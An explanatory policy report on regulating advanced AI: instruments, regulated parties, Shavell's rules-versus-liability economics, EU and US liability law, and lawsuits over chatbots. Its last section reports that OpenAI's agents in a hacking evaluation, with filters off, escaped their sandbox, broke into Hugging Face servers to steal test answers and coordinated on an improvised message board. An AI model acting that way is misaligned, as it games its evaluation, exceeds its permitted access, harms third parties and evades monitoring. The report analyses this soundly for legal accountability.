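# Choosing regulatory instruments, regulated parties and enforcement methods for advanced AI

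## What does a government choose when it regulates advanced AI?

Regulating artificial intelligence (AI) means using public authority to change how people and firms build, sell or use AI systems. Advanced AI here means general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which one company trains and many others use. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, as Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers. AI bills often address very different problems. For example, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with biased automated decisions, while California's SB 53 of 2025 deals with catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

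A government that knows which harm it is worried about must still choose an instrument, a regulated party and a method of enforcement. The instrument is the legal or financial means of changing behaviour. The regulated party is the company or person who must obey or pay. Enforcement requires someone to look for breaches, a way of finding them, and a consequence for those who commit them. A government can vary one of these choices without changing the others. For example, a duty to test a model before release could fall on the company that trained it or on the bank that uses it, and in either case a government inspector, a private auditor or a lawsuit could enforce it. But the choices also constrain one another, since a rule that binds users achieves little if the users are anonymous or abroad.

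### One product, from the chip to the customer

An airline's website might offer a customer-service agent, a program built on a language model that answers passengers, looks up their bookings and issues refunds. A fraudster could get a refund from the agent by typing in a false but convincing story. Several parties would have had some power over the system that made the payment. Curl and Rozenshtein list seven stages from chips to harm, including data suppliers and enabling platforms such as online marketplaces. Five of these stages matter most here.

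A government that wants to control chips has few companies to watch. Nvidia holds 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that leading factories use. But a chip supplier's main power is to refuse a sale, and it cannot see a refund or alter the agent. Researchers have proposed hardware that would let regulators monitor large training runs, and Nvidia will now require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Verifying a chip's location does not show how it is used.

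Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out the computers on which most developers train and run their models. They already meter each customer's use for billing, and they can cut a customer off at once. But they measure only how much computing a customer uses, and inspecting the work itself could expose trade secrets. Cutting off a developer would also disable every product that depends on its model.

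The developer is the company that trains the model. It runs tests that nobody else sees, and it can retrain the model to resist deception, which improves every product built on the new version. If the airline reaches the model through the developer's servers, the developer can also watch for abuse and withdraw the service. A developer that has released its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download can never withdraw the model. Either way, the developer doesn't know the airline's refund policy well enough to tell a proper refund from a fraudulent one.

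The airline is the deployer, the firm that builds a developer's model into a product or uses it in its business. It writes the agent's instructions, decides which payment systems the agent can access, caps refunds and can require staff to approve large ones. It holds the records of past conversations and can take the agent offline without affecting anyone else's product. The airline usually cannot fix a weakness in the underlying model and may not know that one exists.

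The user, here the passenger or the fraudster, gives the finished system its instructions. Users see their own conversations and can stop only their own use. The fraudster could have avoided the loss simply by being honest, but a person behind an anonymous account is hard to find.

Control is therefore bluntest at the top of the chain, while those near the bottom know the most about the circumstances. Curl and Rozenshtein compare a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on the machine around it. They also warn against treating each stage as a separate company. Google is a cloud provider, data supplier, developer and deployer, so they recommend regulating the role a company plays in causing a harm.

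### Four instruments

A command rule is a legal duty to do or not do something, backed by sanctions. Illinois, for example, banned AI therapy chatbots in 2025 out of concern for users' safety. Such a rule makes people's obligations clear in advance, provided the legislature knows what to require or forbid.

A financial incentive makes an activity more or less expensive without banning it. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the damage that an activity does to outsiders. A subsidy instead makes an activity cheaper. The closest AI example is CalCompute, a public computing cluster planned under SB 53, which would give researchers computing power they could not otherwise afford. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* treats the project as a sign that the state regards safety and innovation as complementary. Government purchasing can also create incentives,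 because suppliers compete on whatever measures the buying agency sets.

Under self-regulation, firms write their own rules and police themselves. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary text that President Trump described as corporate "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the signatories promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, and outside evaluation. After a White House meeting on 3 December, the government announced target dates of the end of 2026 for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for a first compliance review by an independent board committee, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

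Liability makes a party pay for harm it has caused. The parents of a sixteen-year-old have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. California's AB 316, a 2025 law, prevents defendants in such cases from avoiding responsibility by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. An airline sued in California over its AI agent's conduct could not use that defence, although the claimant would still have to prove the rest of the case.

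Governments often combine these instruments. SB 53 is a command rule, but it requires each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. Promises can also acquire legal weight later. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that voluntary commitments like those in the Accord can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may well look at what its competitors promised.

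Lawyers also sort instruments by timing. An ex ante instrument, such as a licence or a compulsory test, applies before harm occurs, while an ex post instrument, such as an award of damages, applies afterwards. Liability has effects at both stages, because compensation follows the harm but the prospect of paying it influences earlier decisions. Timing also determines who bears the cost at first. Developers pay for compliance in advance and usually pass the expense on to customers, whereas under liability the victim bears the loss until a court or a settlement shifts it.

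None of the instruments has much effect without enforcement. A company that expects a one-in-twenty chance of paying a $1 million fine faces an expected penalty of $50,000. If obeying the rule costs more than that, the company saves money on average by breaking it. Even self-regulation needs somebody to check compliance, which is why the Accord includes auditors and board committees.

### Why markets may undersupply safety

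Companies have their own reasons to avoid accidents, such as keeping customers and protecting their reputations. The economic case for regulation rests on market failure, which occurs when buyers and sellers, each pursuing their own interest, leave society worse off than it could be.

One source of market failure is the externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing programme costs a developer $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The tests prevent $5 million in expected harm, so society gains from them. But if the developer would bear only $100 million of the damage, its own expected saving is $1 million, and it has a financial reason to skip the tests. The airline's refund agent is a milder case, because the airline loses its own money when the agent fails. A model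 that helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers harms people who never bought anything from the developer or the deployer.

A further difficulty is that developers know how their models performed in testing, and buyers mostly do not. If customers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, the careful ones struggle to charge more for their care. Car buyers can consult crash-test results published by a US government agency. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts that practice with the federal centre that assesses AI models, which has stopped publishing its research. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a similar gap for psychological harm, where the platforms suspected of causing it often have sole control of the data needed to measure it.

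Competition can make both problems worse. Two developers might each prefer that both spend an extra month on testing, yet each may release early for fear that the other will take its customers. Curl and Rozenshtein accept that such pressure can lead developers to cut corners on safety work that brings no commercial advantage. But they also argue that with several developers in the market, one may catch a fault that another missed, and one developer's failure is likely to do less damage than a dominant firm's. Racing is therefore a reason to watch which kinds of safety spending customers reward, but it does not show that fewer competitors would be safer.

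*Governing Hyperobjects*, an essay in the Network Law Review, disputes that this framework suits AI at all. It classes AI as a hyperobject, a philosophical term for something too large and dispersed for anyone to observe whole, with global warming as the standard example. It argues that regulators cannot contain AI from outside, and that societies should instead embed rules in the technology itself through tools such as programmable contracts. The argument has some force for effects that no single company causes, such as a gradual loss of trust in information. But the essay concedes that any particular AI system in production is an ordinary object that governments can locate and regulate. Laws generally bind particular companies and products, so this concession covers most of what a legislature would try to do.

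### Why regulation can fail

A market failure justifies intervention only if the government can do better, and regulators have their own failings, most obviously a lack of knowledge. The US centre that tests advanced models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. OpenAI, whose models the centre is meant to assess, has urged policymakers to increase the centre's funding. More money would solve only part of the problem, because experts have no settled definition of "safe enough" and developers may tune a model to pass a known test without making it safer.

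Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Concentrated industries can afford heavy lobbying, and officials who deal with the same few companies for years may grow sympathetic to them. Capture is rarely proven in a particular case. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips. According to the report, the agents investigated until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department then took over the case. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it placed Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. These events are consistent with either capture or an ordinary referral.

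Compliance also costs money, and fixed costs burden small firms most. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made this point about differing state rules at a debate described by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He suggested that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too hard. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the association attributes to faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The figure is a weak guide to what any one rule costs. The cost of SB 53 is probably modest for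 the largest developers, since much of the law codifies practices they already claim to follow, according to Brookings.

Finally, legislatures revise laws slowly. Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024, postponed its duties until June 2026, and in May 2026, before they took effect, replaced it with a narrower law based on notices to consumers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That conclusion holds only if someone reads the disclosures and can act on them, which an underfunded regulator may be unable to do.

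### What governments use now

The American states that have legislated for the most capable AI models have chosen similar instruments. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as directly harmonised with California's SB 53, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

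The federal government has no comprehensive AI statute. Its firmest controls are on hardware. Companies need licences to export advanced chips to China, and an interim rule of 16 November 2026 addresses the renting of restricted chips through data centres abroad. The government has preferred to make requests of developers. An order of June 2026 asks them to give it up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). It has also used federal money to discourage state regulation, through an executive order of December 2025 that made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year was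 a statute. A bill now before the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would override some state duties on developers, but one of its sponsors is rewriting it so that stronger state laws survive.

The European Union relies more heavily on binding law. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models and high-risk uses. An amendment in force since July has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A voluntary code of practice helps model developers show that they comply.

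The table gives the position in early December 2026. A dash means that the sources named above describe no such measure.

| Government | Command rules | Financial incentives | Self-regulation | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act duties, phased in | – | Voluntary code of practice | Mainly national courts |
| California | Published frameworks, incident reports | Planned public computing cluster | Developer-written frameworks | No "AI acted autonomously" defence |
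| New York | Similar duties from January 2027 | – | Developer-written frameworks | Existing tort law |
| Illinois | Similar duties; AI therapy ban | – | Developer-written frameworks | Existing tort law; biometric privacy suits |
| US federal government | Chip export licences | Broadband funds withheld from states | White House Accord; voluntary pre-release review | Mostly left to state law |

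## When do rules set in advance work better than liability after harm?

California, New York and Illinois impose duties on frontier developers before any harm occurs, while a customer misled by a chatbot often has to sue afterward. The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard explanation of why a government might treat two risks so differently in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He argued that the choice between regulation and liability depends on four factors: whether the government or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

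Two invented cases show how the determinants work. In one, a bank's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can repay a loan early without a fee, which costs her $900. In the other, a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a pathogen that kills thousands of people.

### Applying the four determinants

The party that understands a risk best should usually choose the precautions. A bank that uses a chatbot to discuss loans knows its own loan terms and can read the conversations, and no regulator could write a sensible rule for every such product. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, made the same point about cutting down a tree, since no authority knows how likely a particular tree is to hit a neighbour's garage. Knowledge is more evenly divided when the risk is that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The developer knows how its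 model performs in tests, but government scientists may know better which steps in making the weapon are difficult, and intelligence agencies may know who is trying. Shavell thought regulators were most likely to know more than the parties they regulate where a risk calls for specialised medical or ecological knowledge.

The cases differ more in ability to pay. The bank can easily refund $900, so the prospect of paying gives it a reason to check the chatbot's answers. No developer could compensate the victims of a large epidemic.

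A bank customer who loses $900 because of a chatbot's error knows whom to sue, and a transcript would prove what the chatbot told her, but she may decide that $900 isn't worth a lawyer. If the same error costs 50,000 customers $20 each, probably nobody will sue, and a rule or a public agency becomes more useful even for this ordinary kind of harm. If a terrorist uses an AI model to help cause an epidemic, investigators may never learn which model he used, particularly if he ran a downloaded copy on his own computer. They may also be unable to tell whether he would have succeeded without it.

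Administrative cost, by contrast, favours liability. A liability system costs money only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator must check careful and careless firms alike. Shavell noted that if proper care removed a danger entirely, the threat of liability would cost nothing to administer. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* accordingly suggests that lawsuits may be the cheaper way to control very unlikely events, and a man-made epidemic is one such event. But few companies train frontier models, so checking them all is affordable. The US testing centre's budget is tiny compared with the possible losses, so administrative cost should rarely decide the choice between rules and liability for risks of this size.

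Liability therefore suits the bank's chatbot fairly well, while three of the four determinants at least partly support rules to prevent the epidemic. Shavell believed that societies already did roughly this, leaving everyday accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. He warned against reading too much into the match, because interest groups influence what governments regulate.

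### When the developer cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company behaves as though the harm were no larger than its assets. A person with $30,000, for example, takes the same care to avoid a $100,000 judgment as a $30,000 one.

Suppose that a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, an expected loss to society of $1 billion a year. If the developer has $100 billion in assets, it can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is only $100 million a year. Suppose also that a safety measure costing $300 million a year would halve the risk. The measure would save society $500 million a year in expected harm, more than it costs, but it would save the developer only $50 million, so the developer would decline it.

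The measure would pay for itself only if the developer had $600 billion in assets. A start-up with $50 million and an equally dangerous model would save only $25,000 a year by halving the risk. Liability therefore deters small firms least, and a small firm that skips safety work can also undercut a richer competitor that does it. Concern for reputation adds little, because the calculation already assumes that the developer loses everything it has. Executives may still buy the measure because they don't want to kill anyone, but they would have that motive even without liability.

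Shavell also pointed out that a company with limited assets may take up an activity even if society would be better off without it. His example was an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Similarly, suppose the model above earned its developer $400 million a year and was worth another $200 million to customers. The total benefit of $600 million would be less than the $1 billion in expected harm, but the developer would release the model because it would expect to pay only $100 million. Insurance does not automatically solve the problem, because part of the premium would cover losses that the developer would otherwise never have to pay.

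A rule requiring the safety measure can work even though the developer's assets are limited, because the penalty for breaking the rule can be much smaller than the cost of the disaster. Skipping the measure leaves the developer $250 million a year better off, so complying is cheaper if the expected penalty is more than $250 million a year. A company with $100 billion can pay such a penalty.

But the regulator has to know that the measure works and roughly how large the risk is. If the chance of disaster were 0.05% a year, halving it would save society only $250 million, and a rule that forced developers to spend $300 million would do more harm than good. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities to within a factor of two. The judgment-proof problem means that liability will produce too little care against catastrophes, but regulators can't work out from it how much care to require.

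### Using rules and liability together

Shavell's formal model explains why a government might want both instruments. A firm spends an amount *x* on care, which reduces the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would cause harm *h*. Society wants the firm to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x + p(x) × h*

The firm has assets *y*, and if it causes an accident it faces a lawsuit with probability *q*. Under liability alone, it minimises a smaller sum:

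*x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)*

A firm that cannot pay in full, or that may escape a suit, therefore takes too little care. But it knows its own *h*, so up to the limit of its assets, a more dangerous firm takes more care than a safer one. The regulator in the model knows only how harm varies across firms and must set one standard for all of them. The best standard suits a firm of average risk, so it makes safer firms spend too much on care and allows more dangerous ones to spend too little.

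In Shavell's example, an accident would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the firm. With no liability, the best rule requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows what happens when firms also face lawsuits.

| Firm's assets | Chance of being sued | Better instrument, if the government uses only one | Best required spending, if it uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
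| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Rule | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, combining a rule with liability works best. The rule can be lenient because it matters only to the safest firms, while the fear of a lawsuit makes the others spend more than the rule requires. In the bottom row, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the rule, so it adds nothing. A bank with a chatbot resembles the top row, while a developer facing the risk of a $1 trillion disaster resembles the bottom row for that risk, though it may still respond to liability for smaller harms.

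Shavell's argument for combining rules with liability depends on firms being too poor to pay or able to escape suit. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason that applies even to a rich firm that victims always sue. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, but it often cannot know in advance how much care a court will consider reasonable. This uncertainty distorts its decisions.

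Their 1987 working paper separates two benefits that a firm gets from taking more care. First, accidents become less likely or less severe. The firm undervalues this benefit because it would sometimes escape liability anyway. Second, a court becomes less likely to find the firm negligent. This is worth a great deal to the firm but nothing to society, since it only changes who bears the loss. The firm may take too little care or too much, depending on which distortion is larger.

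The next table illustrates this with invented figures in millions of dollars. Each percentage is the chance that a court would find the developer negligent after an accident. Spending $10 million is best for society in every case.

| Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost, vague legal standard | Developer's expected cost, fairly clear legal standard |
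|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 26 | 16.4 (52%) | 25.0 (95%) |
| 10 | 14 | 24 | 17.0 (50%) | 17.0 (50%) |
| 13 | 12 | 25 | 18.8 (48%) | 13.6 (5%) |

If the legal standard is vague, extra spending barely changes the developer's chance of winning in court, so the developer spends only $6 million. If the standard is fairly clear but leaves some doubt, an extra $3 million almost guarantees a win, so the developer spends $13 million. Kolstad and colleagues cited genetic engineering, then a new technology, as a case where proper care was very uncertain. Proper care is probably similarly uncertain for frontier AI now, which suggests that developers will take too little care.

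A rule requiring developers to spend at least $10 million would correct the underspending in the table, but it would not stop a developer from spending $13 million out of caution. In their general model, Kolstad and colleagues concluded that a standard used alongside liability should be lower than one used alone, as in most of Shavell's example. In a comment on that article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) called the result a conjecture and added a mild assumption to complete the argument.

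Another reason to combine rules with liability is that no payment can fully compensate a person who has died. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers risks that potential victims can partly avoid, and finds that negligence liability by itself is inefficient where compensation is incomplete. Potential victims of an epidemic have fewer ways to protect themselves than a customer who can check her loan agreement, so the article's assumption about victims fits medical chatbots better than bioweapons.

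### When compliance becomes a shield

Critics of combining rules with liability worry that developers will escape liability by showing that they met every regulatory requirement. If courts accept this as a complete defence, developers lose the incentive to do more than the rules require.

In the example from Shavell's model, when firms are well funded and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best rule requires only $70 of care because liability leads riskier firms to spend more. If compliance gave firms immunity, they would all spend $70, including those that could cause $100,000 of harm. The legislature would have to raise the requirement back to $86.12 and lose the benefit of firms' knowledge of their own risks. Shavell wrote that, as a general legal principle, meeting regulatory requirements does not give this immunity. Such immunity seems more dangerous when developers write their own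 safety frameworks, since a developer could promise little, keep its promise and then cite its compliance in court.

There is also a respectable argument for shielding firms that comply with regulation from some or all liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) point out in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts make mistakes. The resulting risk discourages firms from entering a market or inventing new products, even when society would gain more from these activities than the firms would. If a regulator can find out beforehand how dangerous a firm is and set a suitable standard, they argue, compliance should sometimes rule out liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

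The argument is strongest for useful products that cause modest harm, such as the bank's chatbot, because mistaken court judgments could drive them off the market. It is much weaker for catastrophes, where developers already expect to pay too little. It also depends on the regulator having good information, so a developer that has passed a demanding outside test has a better claim to protection than one that has only followed its own plan.

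### Taxes, liability and staged release

Shavell's basic model assumes that firms understand the risks they create, but AI developers may sincerely believe their products are safer than the public thinks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) examines how a government should act when the harm is uncertain and the developer is more optimistic than everyone else.

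Guerreiro and colleagues model one developer and many identical households over two periods. Each licence sold does a small amount of harm to every household, for instance by spreading false information, and the same amount to the developer. In the first period the developer can sell its product to everyone or to a limited group. Guerreiro and colleagues call a limited release beta testing, a term that includes red-teaming, where experts try to make a system misbehave. A larger first release makes it more likely that people will learn how harmful the product is. In the second period the developer can sell to everyone or withdraw the product, which ends the harm.

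Without regulation, the developer releases too readily. Let *b* be the value of a licence to its user, net of any harm to that user, and let *e* be the expected cost of each licence to each household and to the developer. The developer sells if *b* is at least *e*, because it counts only its own share of the damage. With *N* households and one developer, society gains only if *b* is at least *(N + 1) × e*.

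In the model, liability is a tax that the developer pays after harm occurs, equal to all the damage to other people. It works perfectly if the developer and society agree about the risk. Suppose instead, again with invented figures, that customers pay $100 for a licence, and that the regulator expects each licence to cause $200 of harm while the developer expects $50. The developer expects to make $50 on each sale after paying for the harm, so full liability doesn't stop it from releasing the product.

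An upfront tax based on the regulator's estimate of $200 would prevent this sale. Taxes work less well for the initial test. An optimistic developer expects good news from the test, so it values testing more than society does and tends to test on too many people. To correct this exactly, the regulator would need to know what each developer privately believes. Developers would have reason to claim to be more pessimistic than they are, because the ideal tax is higher for optimists. A flat tax per licence can at best suit developers on average.

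Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct control of release solves the problem. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it limits the number of users in the first period, then approves the product or orders its withdrawal based on the results. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. The policy also works when users overlook harm that a product does to them, and when limited liability caps the developer's payments at its sales revenue. Under that cap, liability fails even if everyone agrees about the risk. The British financial regulator has used a similar method since 2015, letting firms try new services on small groups of customers under supervision.

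The result depends heavily on measuring success by society's estimate of the harm, which the model assumes the regulator shares. If the optimistic developer is right, the policy keeps a useful product off the market. The regulator must also be able to calculate the right size for the test. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that regulatory capture, compliance costs and the difficulty of measuring harm could cause problems in practice. They also show that a more complicated tax could match their policy by confiscating the revenue of any developer that departed from the ideal release. The policy's advantage thus comes from controlling how many people get the product, which a government could do by order or by a prohibitive charge.

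Some AI risks fit these assumptions poorly. In the model, harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a small test does little damage. But a single terrorist among a thousand test users could cause an epidemic, so supervised testing by vetted experts is safer than a small public release. Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator that wanted a staged process for a downloadable AI model would have to finish the testing before publication.

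## What standard of liability should apply to harm from AI?

Liability gives developers a reason to take care only if injured people can win in court. The standard of liability determines what a claimant must prove. Someone harmed by an AI system would usually rely on negligence, product liability or strict liability.

### What a claimant must prove

Under negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a firm is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The claimant must therefore identify a particular precaution and show that it was worth taking. A firm cannot excuse itself just by showing that its competitors were equally lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932),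 Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for not equipping their tugs with working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time.

Product liability concerns the product rather than the company's behaviour. The claimant must show that the product was defective, through a manufacturing fault, a poor design or an inadequate warning, and that the defect injured her. In design cases, many American courts also require her to describe a reasonable, safer alternative design. This makes the test similar to negligence, because the court again weighs the drawbacks of a change against its benefits. An alternative design for a chatbot might include a filter that ends conversations about suicide. The developer could reply that the filter would also cut off people who were looking for help.

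Strict liability requires proof only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, where a serious risk remains even when everyone is careful.

| Standard | What the claimant must prove | Effect on care | Effect on the amount of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The firm omitted a reasonable precaution, and the omission caused the harm | Strong if courts can identify reasonable care | Weak, because a careful firm pays nothing |
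| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | Strong where a better design would remove the risk | Weak, because a firm pays nothing for harm from a sound product |
| Strict liability | The activity caused the harm | Strong, up to the value of the firm's assets | Strong, because the firm pays even for harm that care cannot prevent |

The last column reflects Shavell's argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer wants to test a model's hacking skills with its safety filters switched off. The test is worth $1 million to the developer but, even with every reasonable precaution, exposes outsiders to $1.5 million in expected harm. Under negligence, a careful developer would pay for none of this harm, so it would run the test and leave society $500,000 worse off. Under strict liability, it would cancel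 the test. A court applying negligence could in principle ask whether the developer should have run the test at all, but courts seldom have the information to judge how much of an activity a company should undertake.

Strict liability can also discourage activities that benefit society. If the test taught hospitals how to defend their computers, and this was worth $1 million to them, society would gain $500,000 overall. The developer would still cancel the test, because it would pay for all the harm and receive none of the hospitals' benefit. A company that expects full compensation for any break-in also has less reason to secure its own computers, so courts often reduce an award when the claimant was careless.

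### Why AI makes proof hard

The most serious claims about chatbots concern deaths. The parents of a sixteen-year-old who died have sued OpenAI. In Connecticut, a man killed his mother and himself after a chatbot allegedly confirmed his delusions about her, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). Transcripts can show what the chatbot told each user but not what that user would have done without it, which a court must decide when it considers causation. Suicide and delusional violence usually have several causes, and a developer's lawyers will point to causes other than the chatbot.

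Opacity makes fault or a defect harder to prove. The developer holds the test results, training records and internal warnings, and a claimant normally sees them only if a judge lets her case proceed far enough. Even with all the documents, nobody can reliably trace one harmful answer to a particular decision in training. A claimant who cannot explain why the model gave the answer will struggle to identify a precaution that would have prevented it.

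Liability is also harder to establish when a user deliberately misuses the system. Courts often treat a third person's crime as breaking the link between a company's carelessness and the victim's injury, unless the company should have foreseen the crime. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting in the province, claiming that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. The claim focuses on OpenAI's own inaction, but the province may still have to persuade a court that OpenAI had a duty to report a customer. Safety frameworks could help claimants show that a crime was foreseeable, since a developer that has published a plan for preventing cyberattacks would struggle to argue that a cyberattack was unforeseeable. However, this also gives developers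 a reason to keep their plans vague.

### How European law eases the burden

The European Union has responded by changing the burden of proof in its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

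A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company may rebut either presumption. It also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce, and its liability to the victim is not reduced if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

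The directive still lets a company escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. Developers of AI models will probably rely on it often, since new models regularly behave in ways that earlier tests did not reveal. A claimant could answer that outside researchers had already published a way to find the defect.

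Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or the loss of data not used professionally. A bank customer who loses $900 because of a chatbot's mistake has no claim under it and must rely on national contract law or negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume that a proven fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of financial loss or discrimination therefore face different rules of proof in different member states.

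### Chatbot suits in the United States

No American statute gives claimants similar help, and courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her fourteen-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

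State governments have since become the most prominent claimants. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and breach of the state's consumer protection law, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General wants Altman to pay personally for what the state calls his reckless and wilful conduct. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by mid-November. They allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

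Consumer protection claims partly avoid the problem of proving causation. A state that seeks a civil penalty for deceptive marketing generally has to prove what the company told the public and that it was misleading. It does not have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. But the penalty then depends on the number of violations and may have little relation to the damage.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and California's suit

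In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and an unreleased research model. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents exploited an unknown flaw in a software-download tool to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from its production database. The research institute METR found that about 700 agents took part, as reported in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.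 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models.

OpenAI's technical report contains evidence that would support a negligence claim. Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board, and that staff decided not to stop the evaluation. An internal team had seen an agent using the board a month earlier. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Other facts are disputed. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, whereas California says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, could not determine what OpenAI should have done because they had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked,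 according to Mission Local.

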